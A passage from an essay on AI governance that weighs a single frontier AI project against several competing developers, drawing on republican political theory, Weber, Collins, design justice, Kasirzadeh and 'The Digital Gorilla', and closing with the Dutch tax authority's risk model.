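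A republican might still reject the single project. If nobody outside it could stop its leaders, they would dominate everyone from the first day, even if the chance of a coup was only 3%. Five developers could at least resist one another, but they would not automatically be better, since each might also be unchecked. The republican could accept the single project if a court and a legislature could actually overrule it.

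Weber's remark about ministers and their expert officials gives her reason to doubt that the supervision would work. A supervisory board that depended on the project for its information might approve whatever the project's scientists recommended.

Someone using Collins's approach would ask whose risks the figures describe. If the government ran the project, a minority that the police already mistreated might have more to fear from it than the average citizen. Supporters of design justice would also ask who decided the project should exist and whether the public could still reject it.

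Only some of these objections favour having five competing developers. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of decisive risks, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons, and a network of bodies that monitor accumulating harm in different sectors. *The Digital Gorilla* also proposes central oversight, but of competing public, private and open-source developers. It warns that too much centralisation creates a single point of failure, while too little can lead developers to compete by cutting corners. Governments could therefore centralise the supervision of frontier AI but not its development, although developers might then keep racing one another.

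Whichever arrangement they chose, it would not have protected the Dutch families, because the tax authority's risk model did not depend on frontier AI.
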